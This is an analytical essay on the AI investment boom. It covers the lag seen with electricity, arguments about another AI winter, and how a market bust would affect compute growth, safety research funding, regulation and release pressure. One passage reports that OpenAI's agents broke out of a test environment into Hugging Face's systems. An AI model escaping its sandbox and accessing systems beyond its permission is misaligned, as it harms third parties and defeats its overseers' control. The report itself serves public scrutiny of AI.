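The longer trend in productivity is a better guide. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. But ChatGPT appeared almost three years into the faster period, so AI can't explain all of the improvement. The 2.3 percent rate is also close to the average since 1947. In manufacturing, where electric motors eventually raised productivity a great deal, productivity fell by 0.1 percent in the latest year. This is consistent with AI being used mainly for office work so far, but there are many other possible explanations.

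### Could AI be faster than electricity?

A common reply is that AI will pay off much sooner because it runs on computers and networks already in place. An office worker in 2026 can use AI through a browser, while a factory owner in 1900 needed motors, wiring and a nearby power station to use electricity. ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in under four years, whereas electric light had reached only 3 percent of American homes about twenty years after the bulb was invented.

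This argument is convincing about how fast people start using AI, but less convincing about the gains. The Ponemah mill also adopted its motors fairly easily, by changing almost nothing else. An employee who uses a chatbot to draft the same reports for the same meetings has likewise changed little else about the work. Newer technologies also do not always spread faster. Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General purpose technologies* (2005) finds that businesses adopted electricity faster and more evenly across sectors than information technology, even though computers improved far more quickly. Productivity growth slowed at the start of both eras.

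There are better reasons to expect a shorter lag. Offices are less tied to old buildings and equipment than mills were, so a company can change how it handles claims without waiting for a building to wear out. New companies can organise themselves around AI from the start. AI can also help with the reorganisation, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas a dynamo could not help redesign a factory. These reasons make a lag of several years more plausible than one of several decades. But a better model doesn't make it much quicker for a company to decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes and which jobs to combine, or for employees to learn the new arrangement.

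### Paying for the wait

AI sellers need revenue, not a rise in national productivity, and customers can pay long before the reorganisation works. Edison's company sold light from the start, then encouraged businesses to run motors during the day, because lamps needed power mainly at night and so extra daytime power cost little to supply. AI developers likewise sell help with programming and writing while their customers work out what else to use AI for.

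This income depends on the customers' patience. In the J-curve example, the company pays for AI in the year its sales are down 10 percent. Its managers can see the lost sales and the bill, but not the know-how, and they may cancel the contract a year before it would have paid off.

Delay is especially expensive for sellers that borrow. Suppose a builder borrows $100 million for a data centre at 10 percent interest and can't repay anything until customers are ready for it.

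| Wait | Debt at the end |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $133 million |
| 5 years | $161 million |
| 10 years | $259 million |
| 36 years, from the first factory motors to 1919 | $3.1 billion |

Electric motors took 36 years to produce large gains, but many of the loans behind today's data centres fall due within a few years, so even a much shorter lag could be too long. If AI took a quarter as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the large gains would begin in late 2031. A five-year loan from 2025 would fall due in 2030, when the chips it paid for would be old. The borrower could be right that AI would eventually bring large gains and still go bankrupt, unless earlier uses had brought in enough to cover the payments.

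The gains from a general technology may also go to its buyers rather than its sellers. Suppose a bank saves $10 million a year by using AI agents and pays $4 million for them, so it keeps $6 million. If competition among sellers cuts the price to $500,000, the bank keeps $9.5 million and the sellers lose seven-eighths of their revenue from it, while the economy is just as productive as before. Utilities' price cuts similarly benefited factories and helped electricity spread through them.

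EconoFact calls this outcome a "profitability bust", in which the AI industry shrinks and consolidates while the companies using AI prosper. In the latest American figures, for the third quarter of 2026, workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, so businesses seem to be keeping more of what they produce. But the figures combine the companies that sell AI with those that buy it, so they don't show whether the bust has begun.

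An investor who trusts the comparison with electricity might therefore do better to own shares in a wide range of companies that use AI than to lend to a neocloud. Those companies would gain from falling AI prices, and few have to repay a data-centre loan before they finish reorganising. The investor's main risk is overpaying for the shares, if others have had the same idea.

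## The claim that another AI winter cannot happen

Some technologists think AI is now so useful that the field cannot have another winter. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, had told audiences by 2017 that AI had come through its winters and reached an "eternal spring". People who make this claim often mean different things by it, and some of them still expect AI shares to crash.

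### Who makes the claim

At the CES trade show in January 2024, Ng was asked whether generative AI would crash as cryptocurrency had. He said that the business case was stronger than ever and that there would be plenty of uses "even if AI makes no technological progress" (Tech Brew, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who was on stage with him, said the technology was "here to stay".

Caixin Global's *Leading Stanford Scientist Warns of 'AI Winter'* (2017) had reported a gloomier view from a scientist named Li, presumably the same person. She warned that the bubble would burst and funding would shrink if progress fell short of investors' hopes. The two statements are compatible because people can keep using a technology after investors stop funding it.

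The blogger Carlos Fenollosa makes the claim most clearly in *The end of the winters* (2025), where he writes that a new winter "seems pretty much impossible". He accepts that AI companies are overvalued and that some will disappear, but he expects at worst an "AI autumn". He presents the term as new, but Slashdot's *Are We on the Cusp of an 'AI Winter'?* (2020) quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey using it in January 2020, less than three years before ChatGPT's release.

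Fenollosa's conclusion depends on what he counts as a winter. He thinks that if capital dried up, researchers would build smaller and more efficient models. But if capital and research grants both dried up for several years, that would be an AI winter in the ordinary sense, even if researchers used the remaining money well.

In *What the AI doomsters get wrong*, the columnist Wolfgang Munchau (2026) called a 4.8 percent weekly fall in the Nasdaq share index "a correction, not a crash". *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports a 10 percent weekly fall two weeks later, the steepest since 2020, followed by a sharp rebound in share futures. Munchau could still be right, since both falls are small compared with the crash after 2000, when the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value.

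| | Market bust | Vendor shakeout | AI winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2024 | Doubts it | Not addressed | Denies it by implication |
| Li, 2024 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Says only that the technology will stay |
| Fenollosa, 2025 | Accepts it | Accepts it | Denies it |
| Munchau, 2026 | Denies that early November was one | Not addressed | Says only that nobody can un-invent AI |

### What each argument depends on

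Fenollosa and Ng both base their arguments on the money AI products already earn. Grants funded most earlier AI research, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI took in $27 billion from customers in the third quarter of 2026. Fenollosa adds that today's models would stay useful for decades even if they never improved. That may well be true, but a developer can fund research from a useful model only if it can keep charging for the model. If progress stopped, as in Ng's scenario, open-weight models would soon catch up and prices would fall, which would benefit customers but leave developers little money for research. Expert systems were also useful when the last winter began, and XCON was saving DEC tens of millions of dollars a year at the time.

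Optimists also point out that AI now has many rich backers, so no single agency can end the boom. This protects the field only if the backers decide independently. Suppose there are five groups of funders, each with a 20 percent chance of pulling out in a given year. If they decide independently, all five pull out together about once in 3,000 years. Now suppose that one year in ten brings a shock that raises each group's chance of pulling out to 80 percent, and that the chance is 13 percent in other years. Each group still pulls out in about one year out of five, but all five pull out together about once in 30 years.

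The backers of AI are financially connected. Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed their data-centre loans, but Croucher reports that it now intends to be "disciplined and selective" about such support. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier, so a backer can become more cautious even while its own sales are growing rapidly.

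Government spending might replace private investment. Munchau thinks competition with China prevents the United States from abandoning AI, and New Left Review expects technology companies to use that rivalry to win political support and military contracts. This would prevent a winter only if the rivalry lasted and governments spent on a very large scale. Fear of Japan's AI project encouraged American spending in the 1980s, but the project disappointed its sponsors and ended in 1992. Replacing even a third of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026 would cost about $240 billion a year. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a warning from Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's chief economist, that record public debt could limit any attempt to prop up the American economy after a crash. Voters may also object because data centres raise household electricity bills.

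Fenollosa and Munchau's strongest argument is that AI can't be lost. Thousands of people have copies of open-weight models, and a language model doesn't need a team to rewrite its rules every year, as XCON did. This fails as an argument against another winter only because it assumes that investment will continue as long as the technology survives. Lisp survived an earlier AI winter too. A company could run an old open-weight model for years without paying its developer anything.

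A newer argument is that AI speeds up AI research, so a laboratory could keep making progress on less money. The size of the saving depends on whether AI reduces computing as well as staff time. Suppose a laboratory spends $20 million a year on staff and $80 million on computing. If AI halves the staff cost, the same research costs $90 million, which the laboratory can't afford if it has lost half its budget. If AI also finds methods that need half as much computing, the research costs $50 million and can continue in full. Even then, funding would have halved, so the argument is stronger evidence that a winter would do less harm than that one can't happen.

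### How the critics' predictions have fared

People began talking about an AI winter again in the autumn of 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025) traces this talk to MIT's 95 percent figure for failed pilots and to disappointment with GPT-5. Neither predicted 2026 well, because the MIT figure did not measure what most readers thought it did, and much stronger models soon replaced GPT-5.

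In *AI and Its New Winter* (2020), the philosopher Luciano Floridi predicted another winter, which he described as the stage when people in technology, business and the media come to terms with what AI can and can't do. That definition makes a winter almost certain, while Fenollosa's makes one almost impossible. The question is open only if a winter is defined in terms of money. By 2024 Floridi was comparing AI with earlier technology bubbles, including the dot-com and telecoms booms, which is an easier case to defend.

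In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained why people have repeatedly been overconfident about AI. One of the mistakes she describes is treating success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. This criticism fits expert systems better than language models, which do many unrelated tasks. But her warning about overconfidence still applies to anyone who rules out another winter.

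Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has predicted both technical and financial trouble. Progress has overtaken the argument of his *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, May 2026). Marcus can fairly reply that some leading models still guess when they don't know a fact. Agents that run code and tests are also a step towards the mixture of neural networks and symbolic programs he has long recommended. On the financial side, he declared the AI bubble over in *The AI bubble is all over now baby*.

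In a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economist Servaas Storm makes unusually testable claims and concludes that the strategy of building ever-larger models "must fail". The columnist Andrew Orlowski (2026) is the only critic here who named a year, in *2026 will be the year the AI bubble bursts*.

| Critic | Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Making models ever larger must fail | Models have kept improving |
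| Storm | The cost of running models will rise faster than revenue | Hard to square with Anthropic, which spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers in the first half of 2026 |
| Storm | Chips may be economically obsolete in two or three years | Wrong so far, as customers still rent chips introduced in 2022 |
| Storm | The industry can't build all the data centres it has projected | Live, with many American projects delayed or refused |
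| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Use by large companies may have peaked in 2025 | Hard to square with sales in 2026 |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Revenue will probably fall far short of what the build-out needs | Live |
| Orlowski | The bubble will "almost certainly burst" in 2026 | Half right, because shares fell sharply but the largest companies kept raising their spending |

The claims still open are mostly about money, whereas those undermined in 2026 were mostly about what AI can do and whether anybody wants it. The Bulletin's essay cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that building $500 billion of data centres a year would require $2 trillion of annual revenue, and that the industry would fall $800 billion short. Bain's ratio implies that companies can afford to spend a quarter of their revenue on building. The four largest spenders plan $720–740 billion of capital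 spending this year, which at that ratio would require about $2.9 trillion of annual revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue of about $131 billion this autumn. They aren't the whole market, and some of the spending is on warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but adjusting for this is unlikely to close the gap.

Ed Zitron (2026), in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, argues that the cloud companies' AI revenue depends on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can pay their bills. By his figures, OpenAI supplied $24.1 billion of Microsoft's roughly $34 billion of AI revenue in its last fiscal year, or 71 percent. In the latest quarter, OpenAI accounted for about $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, as much as OpenAI took in from all its own customers. Unless OpenAI's sales grow quickly, its investors will have to keep covering nearly all its other costs.

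Zitron's total of $4.6 trillion in obligations is less reliable. He adds what OpenAI owes Microsoft to what Microsoft owes its own suppliers, so the same data centre can be counted twice. Even if he is right about the danger, his argument supports a market bust and a vendor shakeout rather than an AI winter. Microsoft could lose OpenAI's payments and still fund AI research from its other businesses, so Zitron and Fenollosa could both be right.

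### Three busts in four

History is a rough guide to how often such booms end badly. William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical build-out. Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, which is the rate Warren and Gildea report. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak.

The median fall of 58 percent covers only the booms that ended in a bust. If 150 of the 200 booms did, about 75 had falls of at least 58 percent, which is three in eight of all the booms. An investor who concludes from the two figures that the chance of losing at least 58 percent is 75 percent is therefore too pessimistic.

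Gildea narrowed his list first to technologies that had a boom, then to booms that required construction. In their summary, Warren and Gildea don't explain what qualified a technology for the original list or how he told a boom from ordinary growth. These criteria matter because people remember and write about booms that ruined investors. If the list missed 50 booms that ended quietly, the true rate would be 150 out of 250, or 60 percent.

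*The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a second study, which found that 37 of 51 innovations from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries had led to bubbles. That share, 73 percent, is very close to Gildea's figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the two lists probably share many technologies and the studies count different things. The article adds that most of the bubbles were not disastrous.

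AI belongs in Gildea's group because it needs so much construction. Its outside funding and the sale of shares in pure AI companies raise the estimated chance of a bust, while its paying customers lower it. How much each trait changes the estimate should depend on how much more or less often it appears in busts than in other booms. The summary doesn't give those frequencies, so the ones below are invented.

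1. Three busts for every boom that ended well gives odds of 3 to 1.
2. Suppose 20 percent of busts had enough paying customers at this stage, against 60 percent of the other booms. The odds fall by a factor of three, to 1 to 1.
3. Suppose 80 percent of busts had the two warning traits, against 50 percent of the others. The odds rise to 1.6 to 1, or a 62 percent chance of a bust.

Reasonable guesses give a probability well above zero and well below certainty. The investor Paul Kedrosky would probably choose a smaller comparison group. In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong* (2026), he attributes most Western bubbles to one or more of four forces: government, technology, real estate and credit. The fibre-optic boom combined technology and real estate, and the 2008 crisis combined government policy and credit. He thinks AI combines all four, as perhaps only the railways did. A forecaster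 who accepts this has a much closer comparison but very few cases to count.

Gildea's figure also measures busts, which are not always followed by winters. In one of his examples, British bicycle shares collapsed in the 1890s, but people went on buying bicycles. In another, American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for about thirty years after the nuclear boom of the 1970s. An AI winter would mean something similar for data centres.

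### The comfort of a precedent

Adam Tooze, a historian of economic crises, distrusts all such comparisons. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people who feel uncertain turn to a historical story with a reassuring end. Those who warn of a new fascism know that the old one lost, and those who talk of a nuclear arms race know that governments contained it. This comfort makes people underestimate the danger and, more importantly, how new their situation is.

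His main example is the comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project. He argues that the bomb-makers worked for a government, while private fortunes, junk bonds and financial engineering drive AI. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market.

Tooze doesn't discuss AI winters, but his argument applies to both sides of this debate. People who fear AI can take the 1980s as reassurance that it will go away by itself. Investors in AI can draw similar reassurance from the railways, expecting the infrastructure to prove valuable even if a few companies fail. Neither group has a good reason to think the history it has chosen is the one that will repeat.

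The objection is less convincing against an argument that counts many past booms. Someone who has looked at 200 booms has less freedom to choose a pleasant ending than someone who picks one. Not every precedent is comforting, either, and the term "AI winter" itself comes from "nuclear winter." If AI is as new as Tooze thinks, forecasts about it should be less certain, including the forecast that a winter is impossible.

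### Why "unlikely" is easier to defend

*The prospect of an AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates a 5 percent chance of one by 2030, while joking that a blog post's number deserves little weight. It defines a winter as a drop of at least 50 percent in annual global investment in AI. The 28 percent drop in private AI investment between 2021 and 2023 would not have qualified.

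However, spending has grown so fast that even a fall of half may still leave it high. Halving this year's capital spending at the five largest spenders would only return it to about its 2025 level, which the Bulletin was already calling a bubble. A better test for an AI winter would also require research funding to fall, and both to stay low for several years.

On that stricter test, a low estimate is reasonable. Suppose the chance of a market bust by 2030 is 60 percent, and one bust in ten leads to a winter. The chance of a winter following a bust is then 6 percent, or 12 percent if one bust in five leads to a winter. These numbers are guesses, but a critic can dispute each of them separately.

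To show that another winter is impossible, someone would have to show either that a bust cannot happen or that a bust cannot lead to a winter. Gildea's record rules out the first. The evidence on the second is mixed. A winter followed the collapse of the expert-system companies, but none followed the internet crash of 2000, and investment in self-driving companies had recovered by 2026 after falling steeply from its 2021 peak. Three cases are far too few to show that a bust cannot lead to a winter.

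All five arguments could also fail together. In one scenario, models stop improving for two years, open-weight models catch up, and prices fall. OpenAI can't pay for the computing it has ordered, the cloud companies write off data centres, and their shareholders force them to cut research. By then, lenders have already stopped lending, AI-assisted research runs short of computing, and a government with large debts and voters angry about electricity bills declines to step in. Each step makes the next more likely, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the risk. The sequence still seems improbable, mainly because the largest companies could keep paying for research out of profits that don't depend on AI.

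In 1984, Drew McDermott described an AI winter scenario that he called unlikely, and much of it happened within ten years. That one outcome can't show whether he misjudged the odds, but it would have proved him wrong if he had called the scenario impossible.

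## What a market bust would do to AI progress and AI risk

A market bust could slow AI progress even if it never became an AI winter. With less money from lenders and shareholders, companies would build fewer data centres. Developers' computing power would grow more slowly, limiting the size of their largest training runs and the number of experiments they could run to find better methods. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why growth in computing power might depart from its trend before 2030.

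### From a refused loan to a smaller model

A market bust would take time to reduce the supply of computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory four to five. If a bank refuses a loan today, most of the lost computing power would therefore have arrived in 2028 or later.

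In *Bubble Politics*, the policy writer Anton Leicht goes further and argues that a bust wouldn't stop progress, because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of building. He wrote this soon after the release of GPT-5, and some commitments of this kind, such as SB Energy's, have looked weaker since.

Growth in a developer's computing power can slow even if its spending doesn't fall. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and buys 300 more each year for three years. Its total rises to 400, then 700, then 1,000, so annual growth drops from fourfold to 1.75-fold and then 1.43-fold. Better chips would reduce the slowdown, because the same money would buy more computing power each year.

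Epoch AI expects some slowing even without a bust. Investors prefer to build in steps and see what each step earns before building the next, and every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. In 2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of computing power, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it until about 2035. Forecasts of a slowdown have been wrong before. Before ChatGPT's release, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that one might already have begun because training was so expensive. Investors then funded far more training.

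Developers can also protect their largest training runs by moving computers away from other work. Epoch AI thought this could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two, whatever happened to total compute.

Bankruptcies would destroy less computing power than share value, because a chip keeps working when its owner fails. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, an essay about AI safety after a bust, expects the surviving companies to pick up researchers and nearly finished data-centre sites from the failed ones. He thinks a bust could reduce the computing power used for the best models of 2031 to as little as a third of what it would otherwise be. If computing power were growing fourfold a year, catching up would take less than ten months. It would take longer if growth had slowed by then, as he expects even without a bust.

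### A hundredfold increase, years late

Suppose the computing used for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, and a bust cuts this to 1.5-fold. The time needed for a hundredfold increase is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

- Before the bust: log 100 ÷ log 4 = 3.3 years
- After the bust: log 100 ÷ log 1.5 = 11.4 years

The increase arrives about eight years late. Both rates are realistic. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to restrain AI, assumes that the total stock of computing power grows fourfold a year, and the slower rate is close to the roughly 1.6-fold a year at which general-purpose chips ordinarily improved in the 1980s.

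Better algorithms shorten the delay because they get more out of the same computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that they have multiplied effective computing by a further 2 to 6 times a year. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, effective computing grows 14-fold a year before the bust (4 × 3.5) and 5.25-fold after it (1.5 × 3.5).

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Hundredfold increase before the bust | After the bust | Delay |
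|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years | 11.4 years | About 8 years |
| 2-fold | 2.2 years | 4.2 years | About 2 years |
| 3.5-fold | 1.7 years | 2.8 years | About 1 year |
| 6-fold | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | About 8 months |
| 3.5-fold before the bust, 1.4-fold after | 1.7 years | 6.0 years | About 4 years |

In the last row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to computing growth, because researchers need computers to test their ideas.

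These delays all assume that slow growth starts immediately and continues. If companies had already paid for two more years of fourfold growth, the eight-year delay in the first row would shrink to about three years. If growth later returned to fourfold, each year of slow growth would have set computing back by about eight and a half months.

### Do better algorithms need more computers?

The best argument for the last row comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They modelled METR's measure of the length of task an AI agent can complete. With growth rates in logarithms, their model has two steps:

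1. Growth in task length = 0.45 × (growth in training computing + growth in algorithmic efficiency)
2. Growth in algorithmic efficiency = 0.95 × growth in computing for experiments

In this model, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of task length. If both kinds of computing grow fourfold a year, task length doubles about every seven months, the rate Kwa and colleagues measured. If both grow 1.5-fold a year, it doubles about every 23 months.

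Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecasts, in which computing growth slows from about 2028. The model projects that agents able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that agents able to complete them 80 percent of the time will arrive seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow years. This slowdown was planned, and a bust could start earlier and be more severe.

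To check the first step, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so differences in computing should explain most of the differences in task length. They did, although the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. But two families are weak evidence for a forecast that reaches into the 2030s.

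The second step is more doubtful. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how much computing past innovations had needed and concluded that limits on computing alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If the trends it found continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100 chips. Renting that many for two months at October's price would cost about $4 million, which a developer could afford even after a bad bust. But developers have to test many ideas to find a good one, and some that work in small models fail in large ones.

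AI can also do part of the research. Whitfill and colleagues leave this out by assuming that computing power, not the supply of researchers, limits progress. Adding human researchers to their model changes little: halving the growth of computing power would still slow growth in the length of tasks AI can complete by about 45 percent. But the number of AI researchers could grow much faster than the number of human ones.

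*Agreements Have a Clock* and a similar paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), do include AI's help with research. Their models begin when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and end when it surpasses top human experts. By the end, research on the same computers goes ten times as fast as at the start. The pace also depends on how much computing power research gets, not on how fast it grows. Quadrupling the computing power only doubles the pace.

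A bust matters much less in these models. If the whole stretch would take 24 months with no growth in computing, the papers' formula implies that it would take about 15 months with fourfold growth and about 20 months with 1.5-fold growth. A bust that slowed growth from fourfold to 1.5-fold would therefore add about five months. The 24-month figure is invented, but with any other figure, progress in these models would still speed up if computing stopped growing, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' model it would gradually die away.

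The effect of a bust therefore depends heavily on when it comes. A long slowdown in computing could delay new abilities by years if it happens before AI can do most of the research, but perhaps by only months if it happens afterward.

### What happened to research in earlier busts

AI research continued through the second AI winter. Senator describes statistical learning emerging from research laboratories in those years, and an annual conference on data mining began in 1995. Neural networks advanced too. In 1989, Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten postal codes. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a network design that later became standard for speech and translation.

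The internet is an even clearer example of use growing during a bust. The number of people online worldwide more than doubled between 2000 and 2005, while investors were still recovering from the crash.

These cases show that a bust need not stop people from finding new methods or using existing ones. They are weaker evidence about the most capable models, because the neural networks of the 1990s were small enough to train on ordinary computers. Those computers improved every year regardless of AI funding, because offices and households bought them. The breakthrough of 2012 used graphics processors that the games market had made cheap. Today AI companies are among the main buyers of the most advanced chips, so an AI bust could slow improvements in chips as well as purchases of them.

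### More time, less money

People who worry about the dangers of AI, from misuse to a loss of human control, disagree about whether a bust would help. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* says the biggest benefit would be extra time to prepare, because a bust would show that language models are not about to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. But the essay accepts that AI could transform the economy while its sellers fail to profit. Such a bust would not show how close AGI is, and any extra time would have to come from slower growth in computing.

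Extra time also helps only if somebody can pay for safety research. Suppose safety researchers have $100 million a year and three years before a dangerous ability arrives, or $300 million in all. If a bust delays the ability by two years but halves their budget, they have five years at $50 million a year, or $250 million in all, so they get less done despite the extra time.

In the hundredfold example, if algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year, the wait grows from 1.7 years to 2.8, so safety budgets could fall by up to roughly 37 percent before the total safety work done during the wait shrank. If algorithmic progress slows too, budgets could fall by up to about 71 percent.

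Budgets outside the AI companies might well fall that far, because much of the expected money is tied to AI shares. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the share sale price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). A fall of 58 percent, the median for the busts Gildea studied, would reduce it to $47 billion. Only part of the money would go to AI safety in any case.

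TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a market bust would shrink funding for outside scrutiny of AI just as the need for it grew. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which depends on donations and had received a grant of about $36 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving.

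But most of the new money has yet to arrive, so a bust would first cancel expected growth in safety funding. Coefficient's existing money comes mainly from a fortune made at Facebook, now Meta. That makes it somewhat independent of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not of the AI boom, since Meta is one of the biggest spenders on AI.

What would happen inside the companies is harder to predict, since no leading developer of language models has yet gone through a severe bust. The scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assigns half of a developer's computing to making models more capable, 5 percent to safety and the rest to customers. Suppose a developer with 100 units loses 30 but keeps all 45 that serve paying customers. That leaves 25 units for research instead of 55. If the developer splits them in the old proportion, safety research falls from 5 units to 2.3, and work on more capable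 models falls by the same percentage. Safety's share of research shrinks only if managers cut safety by a larger percentage than they cut work on more capable models. They might do so if they think the next model will get the company out of trouble.

### Lawmakers and the public after a crash

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* makes the hopeful case that a crash would help regulation by leaving AI companies short of money and distracted, turning journalists against them, and making the public angry enough to support restrictions.

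Leicht expects nearly the opposite. Many people who work on AI policy earned their credibility by predicting fast progress. If share prices collapse, lawmakers may conclude that these experts were wrong about everything, including the dangers. Leicht thinks support would shift from plans to prevent catastrophes to populist measures against the industry. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* similarly predicts that people would dismiss warnings about AGI risk as sales talk.

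The aftermath of the dot-com boom partly supports both sides. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act within days of WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002, so a bust can produce strict laws quickly. But that law dealt with company accounts and auditors, because investors had lost money to false accounts. After an AI bust, lawmakers might likewise deal with hidden data-centre debt and household electricity bills before dangerous models.

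A little evidence from 2026 suggests that concern about AI can outlast a fall in share prices. AI shares began sliding in June, but in September Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, still found the industry full of talk about slowing down. This is a weak test, because models kept improving and the worst losses came later. Warnings based on what AI systems have already done, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, should hold up best in a crash, because a fall in OpenAI's value would not change what happened.

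### Who would control the strongest models

A bust would probably leave fewer companies able to build frontier models. Cheap second-hand chips are unlikely to help newcomers the way cheap fibre did after the dot-com crash. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, points out that the largest companies could still afford the latest hardware while newcomers used three-year-old chips.

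*How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, describes a force in the other direction. It suggests that a market correction could shift attention from expensive frontier models to open ones that cost less to run, so that smaller companies and countries could compete by applying AI well. Both could happen together, with many more organisations using good models while only three or four companies could afford to build the best ones. Regulators could supervise three or four companies more easily than ten, but those companies would also have more power to resist them.

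Governments might gain control as well. Nextgov's *The AI bubble in Defense* (2025) suggests that defence organisations could take over basic AI research after a bust and use it for their own purposes. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) expects American developers to seek more military contracts while Chinese companies win customers abroad with cheaper models. Part of that argument assumes that language models had plateaued, which later progress has disproved. But military contracts would appeal to a developer whose other customers were cutting back, and the Pentagon had already signed contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

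A bust could also improve China's position by giving it access to more advanced AI chips. The United States restricts their sale to China, where a shortage holds developers back. War on the Rocks' *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (2025) argues that a glut of unsold chips would lead manufacturers to press for looser rules. If they succeeded, a bust would move some computing power to China instead of eliminating it, and American developers might feel less able to slow down for safety. This is one of the more plausible predictions, because chip makers were already lobbying for looser rules during the boom.

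### Pressure to release early

A company that needs cash has a reason to shorten its safety tests. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a month and thorough testing takes two months. Waiting costs $2 billion in either a boom or a bust, but a company with a large payment due next month may not be able to wait.

The pressure is already strong, however. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep offering better models to justify their valuations, and that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. A bust would remove some of this pressure, since investors would expect less growth and weaker rivals would drop out, but it would add pressure from debts and compute commitments. The net effect could well differ between companies. Alphabet could afford to wait, while OpenAI, which still depends on investors' money, probably could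 not.

It would also depend on which customers were left. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects governments and businesses to demand more safety than consumers do, because they have more to lose from a failure. A developer that lost its consumer business but kept its bank customers might therefore test more carefully. CNAS is more worried about developers that use their models mainly inside the company, where governments have trouble seeing misuse or dangerous behaviour. A bust could lead to more internal use if a developer decided its strongest model was worth more for internal research than as a product. The developer would then feel less pressure to release the model early, but outsiders would have fewer chances to find its flaws.
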